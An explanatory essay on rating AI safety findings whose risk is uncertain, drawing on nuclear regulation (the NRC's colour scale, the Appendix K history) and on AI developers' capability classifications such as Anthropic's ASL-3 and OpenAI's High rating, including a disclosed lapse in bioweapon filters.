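# Rating Uncertain AI Safety Findings: Conservative Bounds or Best Estimates

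## What does it mean to rate a safety finding whose risk is uncertain?

Inspectors and auditors of hazardous technology regularly find faults in safeguards, and someone then has to decide how serious each fault is. That decision usually determines the response, which can range from a line in a report to a shutdown. The decision is easy when the overseer knows how often such faults lead to accidents, but often nobody knows this. The overseer can then rate the fault at its plausible worst case, to avoid understating the risk, or at the best available estimate, to match the actual risk as closely as possible. Nuclear regulators have used both policies. Developers and overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice with much less evidence.

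Suppose an auditor examines a company that runs a large AI model and discovers that a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons was off for part of the model's traffic for three weeks. The filter is working again, and nobody knows of any harm. The auditor now has to rate how serious the finding is.

For harm to follow, someone intending to build a weapon would have to be among the unfiltered users during those weeks. That person would have to ask the model for help, get a useful answer, and then succeed at the laboratory work and the release. We can't tell from the known facts whether the gap made no difference because no such person was there, or whether someone was and the consequences are still a year away.

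In one real case of this kind, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging, so Anthropic had to use the raw transcripts. A model read every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either peaceful or hostile ends.

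### Findings, ratings and bands

A *finding* is a specific fault or weakness that an inspection, audit, test or incident review has established. In the invented case, the gap in the filter is established, but its seriousness is uncertain. A *rating* is the level of seriousness someone assigns to the finding. A *band* is one level of the rating scale, with a lower and an upper limit.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's power reactors, rates findings on an unusually explicit scale. Its manual chapter *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets out the procedure of the same name (SDP), which gives every finding one of four colours. The colour helps determine how closely the NRC then engages with the plant's operator. When the NRC can quantify a finding, the colour depends on how much the fault adds to the core damage frequency, the expected number of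 accidents per year that damage the reactor's core.

| Colour | Added core damage frequency per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in 1,000,000 | very low |
| White | above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | low |
| Yellow | above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | moderate |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | high |

A parallel set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early on.

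White and Yellow each span a factor of ten. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) explains that this spacing leaves room for variation in the assumptions behind an estimate. Two analysts whose estimates differ by a factor of two will often arrive at the same colour. But if the risk a fault adds is known only to lie between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 2,000 per year, the fault could be any of the four colours, depending on which number in that range the rater picks.

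### The risk that the fault adds

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI. An AI model poses some risk even with all its filters on, just as a reactor does even when everyone does their job. A finding's rating is about how much risk the fault added to that baseline.

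The NRC calculates this difference by averaging over a year. The plant spends a fraction *t* of the year with the fault and the rest of the year without it, so the added frequency is

$$\Delta F = (F_{\text{fault}} - F_{\text{baseline}}) \times t$$

Suppose a plant has a baseline risk of 2 in 100,000 per year, and a broken pump raises it to 10 in 100,000 per year while it stays broken. Over a full year the fault adds 8 in 100,000, which makes it a Yellow finding. Over three weeks, about 6% of a year, it adds roughly 5 in a million, which makes it a White finding.

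The baseline already includes random breakdowns and planned maintenance. If a fault caused by poor work coincides with a chance failure elsewhere and a scheduled test, the SDP rates only that fault, even though the three together could look very serious. The NRC also separates the fault from its cause. If a pump does not run because nobody wrote a proper maintenance procedure, the pump's state is a degraded condition, and the failure to write the procedure is the deficiency the operator has to answer for.

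For the filter, an auditor should compare the three weeks with the gap to the same three weeks with the filter working. A working filter still misses some requests, and a determined person might have used another company's model or the published literature. The fault added only the risk beyond what these would have left anyway. An auditor who rated the whole danger of AI-assisted biological weapons would have to put every lapse in the filter in the top band, whether it lasted a minute or a year. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a fault because the background risk is already large.

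Rating a fault only by the risk it added leaves out what it reveals about the whole system, as Anthropic's case shows. The company judged it very unlikely that the eleven-month gap had raised real-world risk. But it also concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it didn't know about. The Next Web reported that it raised its February rating of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low" because the February assessment had overlooked the feedback platforms. A fault that added almost no risk can therefore still be a good reason to think worse of the whole system, but that judgment should be reported separately, alongside the fault's rating.

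### Bounds, worst cases and best estimates

A *conservative bound* is an estimate of risk set high enough that the true risk is unlikely to exceed it. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by UK nuclear operators, gives an example in which a worker's estimated radiation dose in an accident is 60 millisieverts under conservative assumptions and 15 under a best estimate.

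A *plausible worst case* is the most harmful outcome that informed people still consider credible. For the filter gap, it is the worst outcome that biologists and security specialists would not rule out, rather than the worst imaginable one, a pandemic without limit. These experts may well disagree about what that outcome is. Unlike a bound, a plausible worst case describes an outcome without specifying its probability. Someone who rates a finding at its plausible worst case often treats that outcome as though it were the expected one.

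Data on radioactive waste show how far a conservative bound can be from the mean. The Safety Case Forum describes 10,000 consignments with a mean activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels. Of these, 90% are below 2.0 and 99% are below 3.4, but the highest so far is 29. A bound of 2.0 is almost seven times the mean, and one in ten consignments will still exceed it. A bound of 29 is about a hundred times the mean, and the next consignment could still exceed it.

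A *best estimate* is meant to be neither high nor low, but the term can refer to at least three different numbers. Suppose seven earlier faults of one type caused losses of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 50 million dollars.

- The most likely value, or mode, is 1 million, the figure that occurs most often.
- The median is 3 million, with as many losses above it as below.
- The mean is 10 million, the total of 70 million divided by seven.

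The mean, the median and the most likely value are all defensible as a "best estimate", and the largest is ten times the smallest. The mean has a clear advantage for anyone who has to plan for many such faults, because seven times the mean of 10 million gives the true total of 70 million, while seven times the median gives less than a third of that. The Safety Case Forum also prefers the mean when data are lopsided, and warns that the most likely value can be seriously optimistic. But the mean depends heavily on rare extreme losses, which people usually know least about. Without the single loss of 50 million, it falls to about 3.3 million. It can also be high compared with a typical loss, and here it is higher than six of the seven losses.

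### Why AI findings are harder to rate

Reactor meltdowns are too rare for the NRC to rate findings by counting them, so it relies on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the chances of individual failures into the chance of an accident. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and the plant's design determines which combinations lead to core damage. The NRC wrote *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* because the risk of some reactor findings is still hard to estimate with the available quantitative tools. For most findings, though, analysts have an accepted model to start from.

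Overseers of AI have no such model. PRA has typically relied on historical failure data and well-understood behaviour, and AI systems offer little of either, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) points out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to identify what is missing. The catastrophes that the models should predict have not happened, and near-misses are poorly documented. Nobody can check a model of AI-assisted biological attack against past records, as an actuary can with a flood model, and waiting for those records would defeat the purpose of predicting attacks before they happen. Even in computer security, where incidents are plentiful, common vulnerability databases typically do not record whether AI played a part.

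Adversaries make the risk harder to estimate. An attacker who learns that a filter is off has a reason to send requests through the gap, whereas a pump does not break because another pump is down for repair. The number of attempts then depends on the fault itself, and figures from normal operation may not predict it. Anthropic wrote of its feedback platforms that, before April 2026, a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. In one instance, which Ortutay (2026) described in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the ability of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to spread and evade immunity. The blocked request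 is evidence that people attempt misuse, but it does not show how many other attempts went unseen or how far any of them would have got.

Any available data also go out of date quickly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which quantifies the risk of AI-assisted attacks, warns that sources more than a year old may not reflect the current situation, because attackers, defenders and police keep reacting to one another. The AI models change too, so by the time an analyst has worked out how much last year's model could help an attacker, the filter may be applied to a more capable model.

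Specialists also disagree on a method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for the most advanced AI "nascent" compared with other safety-critical sectors. Fault trees, event trees and networks of conditional probabilities all have advocates, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which suits which risk. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although a system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next. Correcting this is laborious because the number of pairwise links to estimate grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to forty-five with ten.

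Developers have many test scores, but a score on a test of dangerous knowledge measures a capability. Touzet and colleagues argue that such a score can only be an input to a risk model, because it includes neither the probability of harm nor the amount. Few safety tests provide a rating scale either. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveys, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

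Analysts can model only a few of the ways in which an AI system might cause harm, and whatever they leave out counts as zero. Participants in the workshop therefore suspected that many current methods produce lower bounds on the total risk. An auditor could, in good faith, report a figure from such a model as a best estimate when it is too low. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require upper-bound estimates, whereas deciding which safeguard to improve first may require only rough directional estimates.

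### Over-rating and under-rating

Over-rating means giving a finding a higher band than its true risk warrants, and under-rating means giving it a lower one. Events rarely reveal either mistake. A fault that adds 1 in 5,000 per year to a reactor's core damage frequency is Red on the NRC's scale, but if someone labelled it Green, there would almost certainly be no accident and the label would look right. Likewise, the filter's three quiet weeks are consistent with a harmless gap and also with a serious risk that happened to cause no harm.

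Over-rating and under-rating a finding harm different people. When an auditor over-rates the filter gap, the developer has to make urgent repairs and may have to delay a release. Biologists with legitimate questions may face a stricter filter. The overseer's staff spend time on this finding that they could have spent on another, which can also harm the public if the neglected finding was worse. Most of these harms appear soon, and the people affected know whom to complain to.

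Under-rating a finding hurts no one at first. The developer saves money and the overseer closes the file, but the cause of the lapse may remain and lead to another. Any later harm would fall mainly on people who had no say in the rating and may never have used the model. The developer would also suffer, through lawsuits and lost trust, but it can lose no more than it owns, and the harm from an epidemic could exceed that.

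This gives raters reasons to rate too high or too low. A developer that rates its own finding suffers much of the harm from a rating that is too high, but only part of the harm from one that is too low. A public overseer can have the opposite incentive, because excess caution burdens the company, while the overseer is blamed after an accident. An outsider who sees only the band cannot correct for either bias without knowing whether the rater used a bound or a best estimate and, if a best estimate, which of the three.

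## How did nuclear regulators use worst-case assumptions, and how do they rate findings now?

The NRC has used both bounds and best estimates, but largely for different purposes. Its worst-case assumptions come mostly from analyzing reactor designs to determine whether a plant could survive an accident that has never happened there. An inspection finding concerns something that has already gone wrong. The operator has usually fixed the fault before anyone rates it, and the rating mainly determines how much more attention the plant gets. The NRC's technical basis for the SDP gives this as a reason to tolerate more uncertainty in a rating than in a licensing decision, which could affect the plant's risk for the rest of its working life. The design rules are therefore a poor precedent for rating findings at their worst case, but their history shows how worst-case assumptions can change once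 there is evidence.

### Emergency cooling and Appendix K

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, because its fission products keep decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) has to get water back to the core before the metal tubes that hold the fuel, called cladding, overheat. In January 1974, after long hearings, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued rules for showing that this system would work. Operators had to calculate the course of such an accident and show, among other things, that the cladding would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

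Appendix K to the rules set out how operators had to do the calculation. Travers (1999), in *Rulemaking Plan*, lists some of its conservative assumptions. Analysts had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, in case the instruments read low. They took the decay heat from an industry standard and added 20%. They used the power distribution that gave the worst result out of all those that might occur in the core during the operating cycle. They made similar choices about how the cladding would swell and rupture, how the water would rush out, and how well the returning water would carry heat away.

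Travers, who was the NRC's executive director for operations, explains that these margins were necessary because there was so little experimental evidence on how a plant would respond. Nobody knew the distribution of the cladding temperature, so the regulator could not take its 95th percentile. It could only choose a high value for each input and trust that the result would be high too.

Researchers ran the experiments over the next decade. In 1985 NRC staff drafted a proposal to relax the rules, which Minners reviewed for the agency in *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide*. According to the draft, the NRC had by then spent over $700 million on emergency cooling research, and other US agencies, the industry and foreign researchers had together spent about the same amount. At LOFT, a small test reactor in Idaho where researchers simulated loss-of-coolant accidents,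 temperatures were more than 600°F lower than Appendix K's methods predicted. Appendix K's prescribed decay heat alone was more than 20% too high in the first phase of an accident.

The bound had held, but it was very loose. To keep the calculated temperature under the limit, some plants had to restrict power in parts of the core, even though the real temperature would have been far lower. Minners, a branch chief, thought the NRC bore some responsibility for this because it had knowingly imposed an overly conservative rule. A colleague had argued that the agency should propose only changes that improved safety and leave cost-saving ones to the industry. Minners disagreed because he expected the savings to go to electricity customers, who had only the government to speak for them.

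### What the 1988 amendment allowed

The staff considered keeping the rule, correcting only those parts of Appendix K that research had shown to be wrong, or allowing realistic calculations and lowering the 2,200°F limit to compensate. They recommended keeping the limit and allowing realistic calculations, provided that the operator also worked out how uncertain those calculations were.

The NRC adopted that approach and set out the terms in the Federal Register (1988). An operator may now model the accident as realistically as the evidence permits, but must compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in the result, and show a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC considered 95% high enough. Suppose a realistic model puts the most likely peak temperature at 1,500°F, with a 5% chance of more than 1,800°F. The operator then has to compare 1,800°F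 with the limit of 2,200°F.

Engineers call this a best-estimate method, but the value compared with the limit is still a conservative bound. The difference is that people could now say how conservative it was. In 1985, Minners had supported the revision but called its treatment of uncertainty "a fatal flaw", because the draft did not specify how high a value the operator had to compare with the limit. Reviewers would have had to decide that for each plant. The final rule only partly met his objection. It requires "a high level of probability", but the 95th percentile appears only in the NRC's explanation.

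Most of the public comments came from the nuclear industry and favoured the change. One critic called it illegal because it rested only on cost savings, and saw nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC answered that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as the uncertainty does. It wrote that Appendix K had served the public well in 1974, but that keeping margins now known to be very large would use resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It admitted that this benefit was hard to quantify. According to the notice, a plant that could raise its power by 5% would save between $18 million and $127 million in replacement energy over time. The notice gives no comparable figure for the safety improvements, and the rule did not require operators to spend the savings on them.

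The same critic cited the Reed Report, a 1975 study by the reactor maker General Electric that complained of poor understanding and small margins. The NRC replied that much of the report had been right in 1975, but that most of the relevant research had come afterwards. The critic also pointed out that some full-scale experiments were unfinished, and the NRC answered that operators would have to include the remaining uncertainty in their calculations anyway. An anonymous person from the industry wrote that the rule was unsound and that experts inside the companies would be afraid to say so. The NRC dismissed this because the writer gave no specifics.

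NRC Commissioner James Asselstine had asked whether the rule should require an explicit extra margin of conservatism. The agency decided against it because adding a margin on top of the uncertainty analysis would have defeated the purpose of a realistic calculation.

In the notice, the NRC acknowledged that the change could reduce safety in some ways and improve it in others. Operators might install less emergency equipment or test it less often. But greater freedom in arranging the fuel would let them reduce the neutron bombardment that makes the reactor vessel brittle, so the vessel would be less likely to crack when cold water hits it. The margin against pipe breaks had thus made it harder to guard against vessel cracking. The NRC expected the net effect to vary from plant to plant. It also thought large pipe breaks were so improbable that the choice of method would make little difference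 to public risk, and it let operators keep using Appendix K indefinitely.

### A low assumption inside a high calculation

Research had also shown that one formula accepted by Appendix K erred in the other direction. The Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, used to calculate heat transfer from the fuel to the coolant, overstated the cooling under some conditions and could make the calculated temperature too low. The NRC removed it from the list of acceptable formulas but let operators keep it in models that already had approval. Comparisons had shown that those models still gave temperatures well above those from the agency's own realistic computer codes. An operator would lose this permission once changes to its model lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more.

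The NRC could make that allowance in 1988 because it could measure the overall margin. In 1974 nobody could have known that one of the assumptions was low, or checked whether the high ones outweighed it. A calculation built from deliberately high inputs is a reliable bound only if it contains no unnoticed error on the low side, and analysts usually cannot tell whether it does until someone builds a realistic model to compare it with.

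The amendment also changed what operators had to report when they found errors in their models. They must add up the sizes of all the corrections, regardless of direction, and tell the NRC within 30 days if the total exceeds 50°F. An error that made the calculated temperature 40°F too high and another that made it 40°F too low count as 80°F, even though they cancel out. Several commenters wanted to report only errors that had made a model look safer than it was. The NRC rejected this in the Federal Register notice, reasoning that a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model.

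A decade later, Travers proposed revising even the 102% power assumption. Companies had developed instruments that measured a reactor's power more accurately, so under the proposal operators could justify a margin smaller than 2%. Those who did not want to do this work could keep using 102%.

### How far realistic modelling moved the estimates

The Appendix K experiments concerned fuel temperature. For harm to the public, the clearest comparison is between two studies of severe accidents sponsored by the NRC. In 1982 Sandia National Laboratories studied how a reactor's location affects the consequences of an accident. The study's most severe case was a core meltdown in which all the safety systems fail and the containment building is breached early. In 2012 the NRC published its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, which modelled specific accidents at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania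 and Surry in Virginia in much greater physical detail.

| | 1982 siting study, most severe release | 2012 analyses, without successful emergency measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the core's caesium released | 67% | about 2% or less |
| Average early deaths, Peach Bottom | roughly 90 | essentially none |
| Average early deaths, Surry | roughly 45 | essentially none |

The estimate for caesium, which causes much of the long-term contamination, fell by a factor of more than thirty. In the newer models, accidents generally unfold more slowly, giving people nearby more time to leave, and more of the radioactive material stays inside the plant. The 2012 study still predicted a small added risk of cancer in later life.

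Better physics explains only part of this difference. Sandia's analysts postulated their worst release to compare sites and did not derive it from a particular accident at either plant. The later team chose its accidents partly by frequency, leaving out those it expected less than about once in a million years of operation, or once in ten million years for accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment. The comparison shows how much an estimate can fall when analysts replace a postulated release with a modelled one. It does not show that the excluded accidents are harmless, because a rarer accident could release more.

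By then realism had long been official policy. In 1995 the NRC issued a policy statement calling for wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), partly to help remove unnecessary conservatism from existing requirements. The NRC also asked that the assessments behind regulatory decisions be as realistic as practicable. It kept older protections such as defence in depth, the practice of having several independent safeguards in case one fails. In effect, the NRC stayed cautious in the design of plants and the limits they must meet, but asked for realistic risk estimates. It based the SDP, introduced in 2000, on this policy.

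### How a finding gets its colour

An inspector first has to establish that the operator's own poor performance led to the fault, and then decides whether the problem is more than minor. A minor problem does not count as a finding and gets no colour.

The inspector then works through screening questions meant to quickly pick out the findings that are Green with high confidence. For some kinds of finding, the inspector also has a simplified risk tool, which the NRC wants to be conservative as far as possible. High assumptions can settle a case with little analysis, because a finding that is Green even when the tool exaggerates its risk would stay Green under a more careful estimate. The operator still has to correct the fault behind a Green finding.

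Inspectors can use the same logic when it is unclear whether a requirement applies to a piece of equipment and finding out would take a lot of work. If the issue would be no worse than Green even if valid, the NRC allows them to drop it, subject to some further conditions.

Staff must justify any colour above Green with a detailed risk evaluation, so a finding that fails to screen out as Green does not automatically become White. Specialist risk analysts carry out the evaluation using a computer model of the plant. They must address any assumption in the simplified tool that they know to be inaccurate or incomplete for the fault in question. They aim for an estimate close to the truth, so they keep the high assumptions used for screening only if the evidence supports them.

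Worst-case and average assumptions give different estimates of how long a fault lasted. Suppose a standby pump passes a test, fails the next one 30 days later, and takes two days to repair. If nobody knows when it broke, the worst case is that it was out of action for 32 days. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook for these analysts, has a formula that adds the repair time to half the interval between the tests, which gives 17 days. That is the average if the pump was equally likely to break on any day. The added risk is proportional to the time, so assuming the worst case would almost double the estimated added risk. When there is evidence that the fault was there from the start, for example because someone installed a part wrongly, the analyst counts the whole interval.

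A panel of NRC managers, the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel, chooses the colour after reviewing the analysts' evaluation. If its preliminary rating is above Green, the operator can respond in writing or at a public conference before the panel makes its final decision. The managers also weigh considerations outside the model, including those that lower the risk. They can decide without the operator's agreement, and the staff do not have to prove every assumption.

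The NRC's review panel needs the best available information, which the agency defines as information that is accessible, applicable and ready for use at the time of the review. If an operator cannot supply better evidence within a reasonable period, the panel goes ahead without it. The agency aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. It has found that further rounds of analysis were often not worth the effort, given that the purpose is to decide what the NRC should do next, such as whether to send more inspectors.

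### The rule against deliberate bias

The technical basis document requires judgments in a risk evaluation to be reasonable and based on the best available information. NRC staff may not deliberately raise an estimate merely because it is uncertain, when the true value could as easily be lower as higher. This rule applies the 1995 policy to findings, and its purpose is to keep the assumptions that most affect the result as realistic as practicable.

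The rule also forbids offsetting one bias with another. An analyst who suspects that the model underestimates the chance of a fire must correct that estimate, rather than assume that a pump is less reliable than the data suggest. This is stricter than the allowance the NRC made for the Dougall-Rohsenow formula in 1988. The difference is justified because the agency had measured the net effect in the cooling models, while an analyst with a new finding has usually measured neither error and so doesn't know whether they cancel out. Even if the errors cancelled out for one fault, they might not for the next, in which the fire could matter a great deal and the pump not at all.

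As an exception, an analyst may set an uncertain factor to its most pessimistic value to show that it does not affect the colour, as long as the analyst documents why. Suppose a finding comes out at 4 in a million per year on the assumption that operators would get the failed pump going by hand half the time. If someone disputes that assumption, the analyst can assume no successful repairs at all. The figure doubles to 8 in a million, which is still White, so nobody has to resolve the dispute. If the pessimistic value had given 12 in a million, which is Yellow, the analyst could not rate the finding on that basis and would have to find out how likely successful repairs were.

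### What the 2002 review found about the simplified tools

In 2001 Troy Pruett, a senior analyst at the NRC, formally objected to how the SDP's simplified evaluations were working, and the agency's inspector general also found weaknesses in them. The NRC set up a task group, which took the views of 160 people inside and outside the agency and reported its conclusions in the *Significance Determination Process Task Group Report* (2002).

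At the time, the simplified tool was a notebook of worksheets for each plant. The first edition had serious errors. Some notebooks left out events that could start an accident, and others were wrong about how much equipment was needed to stop one. The NRC then began checking each notebook against the plant operator's own risk model. By November 2002 it had checked 41, with 30 still to go. People who had used the corrected versions found them much better.

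The more instructive problem was that the notebooks covered only accidents that start inside the plant's own systems while it is running at power. They left out fires, floods, earthquakes, high winds and accidents during shutdown. The notebooks were meant to give high estimates, and used somewhat pessimistic failure rates for equipment and people. But when the NRC looked at four plants whose risk models included external events, it found that at three of them the omission made some equipment seem ten times less important than it was, so a finding about that equipment could have been rated one colour too low.

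An analyst using such a notebook could have believed in good faith that the result was conservative, because every number shown in the notebook was. But the high failure rates did not make the result conservative for a fault whose main danger was fire. The workshop participants suspected that current models of AI risk have the same weakness.

The notebooks settled few cases. In the year to September 2002, the first screening questions settled more than 500 findings as Green, and the notebooks settled another 54. Only 14 findings went through a detailed evaluation, of which 12 were rated White and 2 Red. Careful estimates were feasible for those 14 because rough ones had settled the rest. The group recommended keeping the middle step but simplifying it, with tables of ratings worked out in advance. In its sample table for an unnamed plant, the loss of one high-pressure cooling system is rated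 Green if it lasts less than 3 days, White for 3 to 30 days and Yellow for longer.

According to the report, the NRC's task group thought the best estimate to compare with the colour limits was the mean of the added risk, because the agency had taken those limits from guidelines meant for mean values. The group would accept a single figure from a worksheet if it was close enough to the mean.

Getting the mean right takes some care. Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same type to fail, and the failure probability for that type is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The mean is 0.01, and multiplying it by itself gives 1 in 10,000 for both valves. But if the type is unreliable, both valves are unreliable, so the correct mean is the average of the two squares:

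$$\frac{0.001^2 + 0.019^2}{2} \approx 0.00018$$

This is almost twice as high. The task group estimated that the effect on a plant's overall core damage frequency could reach a factor of two in some cases, and considered it minor compared with the other uncertainties.

The largest uncertainty was about what a fault had actually done to the equipment, such as how likely a leaking steam generator tube was to burst. The choice of risk model mattered little, because the NRC's engineers and the operator's would make different assumptions and any model would then produce two different answers. These judgments drove the dispute in the most contentious cases, including the corroded reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse. The group concluded that when experts differ that much, the average of their assessments has no real significance and should not determine the colour. It proposed that if reasonable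 assumptions led to results more than a hundredfold apart, the NRC should look at traditional engineering considerations such as the loss of safety margins or backup systems.

### Appendix M, for findings that no model fits

The NRC now has a separate procedure for such cases, Appendix M to the SDP, set out in *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019). Staff may use it when another part of the SDP directs them to it, or when none of the usual tools suits the finding and a review panel agrees. They may not use it simply because the colour from the normal procedure seems too high or too low.

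The first step is a rough evaluation to see whether any of the four colours can be ruled out. It uses reasonably conservative assumptions, such as little or no chance that operators could repair the damage in time, and need not involve numbers. If the finding is Green even on these assumptions, the evaluation stops. If it comes out Yellow, Red is no longer plausible, but Green, White and Yellow remain possible.

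The staff must write down which assumptions mattered most, what they do not know, and, where practical, how the result would change under other assumptions. They then consider the finding under several headings:

- how much it weakened the plant's layers of defence and its safety margins
- how badly the equipment or programme had deteriorated, and whether the same problem affected other equipment
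- how long the problem lasted
- what people could have done to recover
- any other circumstance with a clear connection to safety.

Inspectors, engineers and risk specialists weigh these headings together and recommend a colour, and the panel decides. Appendix M has no formula for combining the headings, so two panels could reach different colours from the same facts. This is one reason the NRC cautions against adding considerations that other decision-makers would be unlikely to use.

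Of all the NRC's procedures, this one is closest to rating a fault in an AI system without an accepted risk model. Even here, the conservative evaluation sets only an upper limit on the rating. If it comes out Yellow, the staff still have to consider whether White or Green fits the facts better. The weakness is that assumptions that seem reasonably conservative can wrongly rule out Red if nobody has thought of how the fault could cause a disaster.

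### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Recent political pressure has pushed the NRC towards less caution. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the deployment of new reactors, and in section 507 it also told the agency to look for improvements in its inspections. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of trying to protect people from the most remote risks without enough regard for the costs, and ordered a wholesale revision of its regulations. He also asked the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks in the Reactor Oversight Process, the inspection and assessment programme that includes the SDP.

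The revised SDP, which the NRC attributes to its work under the ADVANCE Act, took effect on May 18, 2026. The agency re-evaluated the criteria for deciding whether a problem is more than minor and moved them from a separate manual chapter into the SDP. It hopes the more structured questions there will leave less to individual judgment. Staff who want to classify a problem differently from the screening result must now take it to a review board and get approval from the director responsible for reactor oversight.

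The evaluation of findings that might be above Green is unchanged. The four colours have the same limits, and a panel still decides using the best available information. But the line between minor and Green also matters, because a minor problem never becomes a finding. If the new criteria turn out to be more lenient, the NRC will record fewer findings even though it rates the serious ones as before. A drop in Green findings after May 2026 would then be weak evidence that the plants had become safer.

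## How do AI developers and regulators treat uncertain risk today?

The NRC's procedure rates faults, but AI developers have published far more about judging how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could, for example, help a person with little training make a biological weapon. The developer uses the results to classify the model and decide which safeguards it needs. Rating a finding comes later, when someone discovers a fault in one of those safeguards. In 2025 two developers classified models without knowing whether the models were dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and explained why. Neither explained in comparable detail how it would rate a fault. Governments have mostly avoided rating faults too, and have instead defined which events developers must report.

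### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

At that time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, linked safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that crossed this threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter than the ASL-2 baseline.

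Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, put the burden of proof on the developer. The company could release a model under ASL-2 only if it could show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Otherwise, it had to use the stronger safeguards, even if the model was probably still below the threshold.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, which stand in for real weapons work. It also did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, and experts who probed it saw more concerning behaviour. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. This evidence didn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but Anthropic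 could no longer rule that out. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and did not come close to the ASL-3 threshold, so Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to it.

Anthropic had decided before the launch to use the stronger protections on its next top model, partly because it wanted them ready before any model needed them and expected to improve them through use. Those reasons would have applied even if Opus 4 had turned out to be harmless.

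The company added classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. It expected them to block some legitimate requests too. It paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. To make the model harder to steal, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

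Anthropic wrote that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold, but it set no deadline for deciding. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) included a plan to maintain or improve those protections. By then, what had begun as a precaution for Opus 4 was the minimum for later models.

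### ChatGPT agent and the High classification

OpenAI faced a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks with several tools. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Models at the next level, Critical, need safeguards even during development. In biology, High meant that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

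OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed evidence. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard literature-search questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But the agent failed all 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio selected from another test. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the agent beat OpenAI's other models but scored below the 42% median for scientists with doctorates.

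Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could help graduate students considerably. But inexperienced users would need laboratory skills and judgment, and some of the agent's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. This was evidence that the agent fell short of a threshold defined by what a novice could do.

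OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition, but treated it as High anyway, because its earlier models had been close to the threshold and several small improvements could together push a model over it. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the previous one, since a developer could then approve any number of small increases. However, it shows only that some model will cross the threshold, not that this one had.

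OpenAI also noted that its tests gave a lower bound on capability, because better prompting or further training might bring out more. Even the NRC's rule against deliberate bias would allow a correction for this error. But OpenAI did not know how large the error was, so it could not tell how much of the High classification was correction and how much was precaution.

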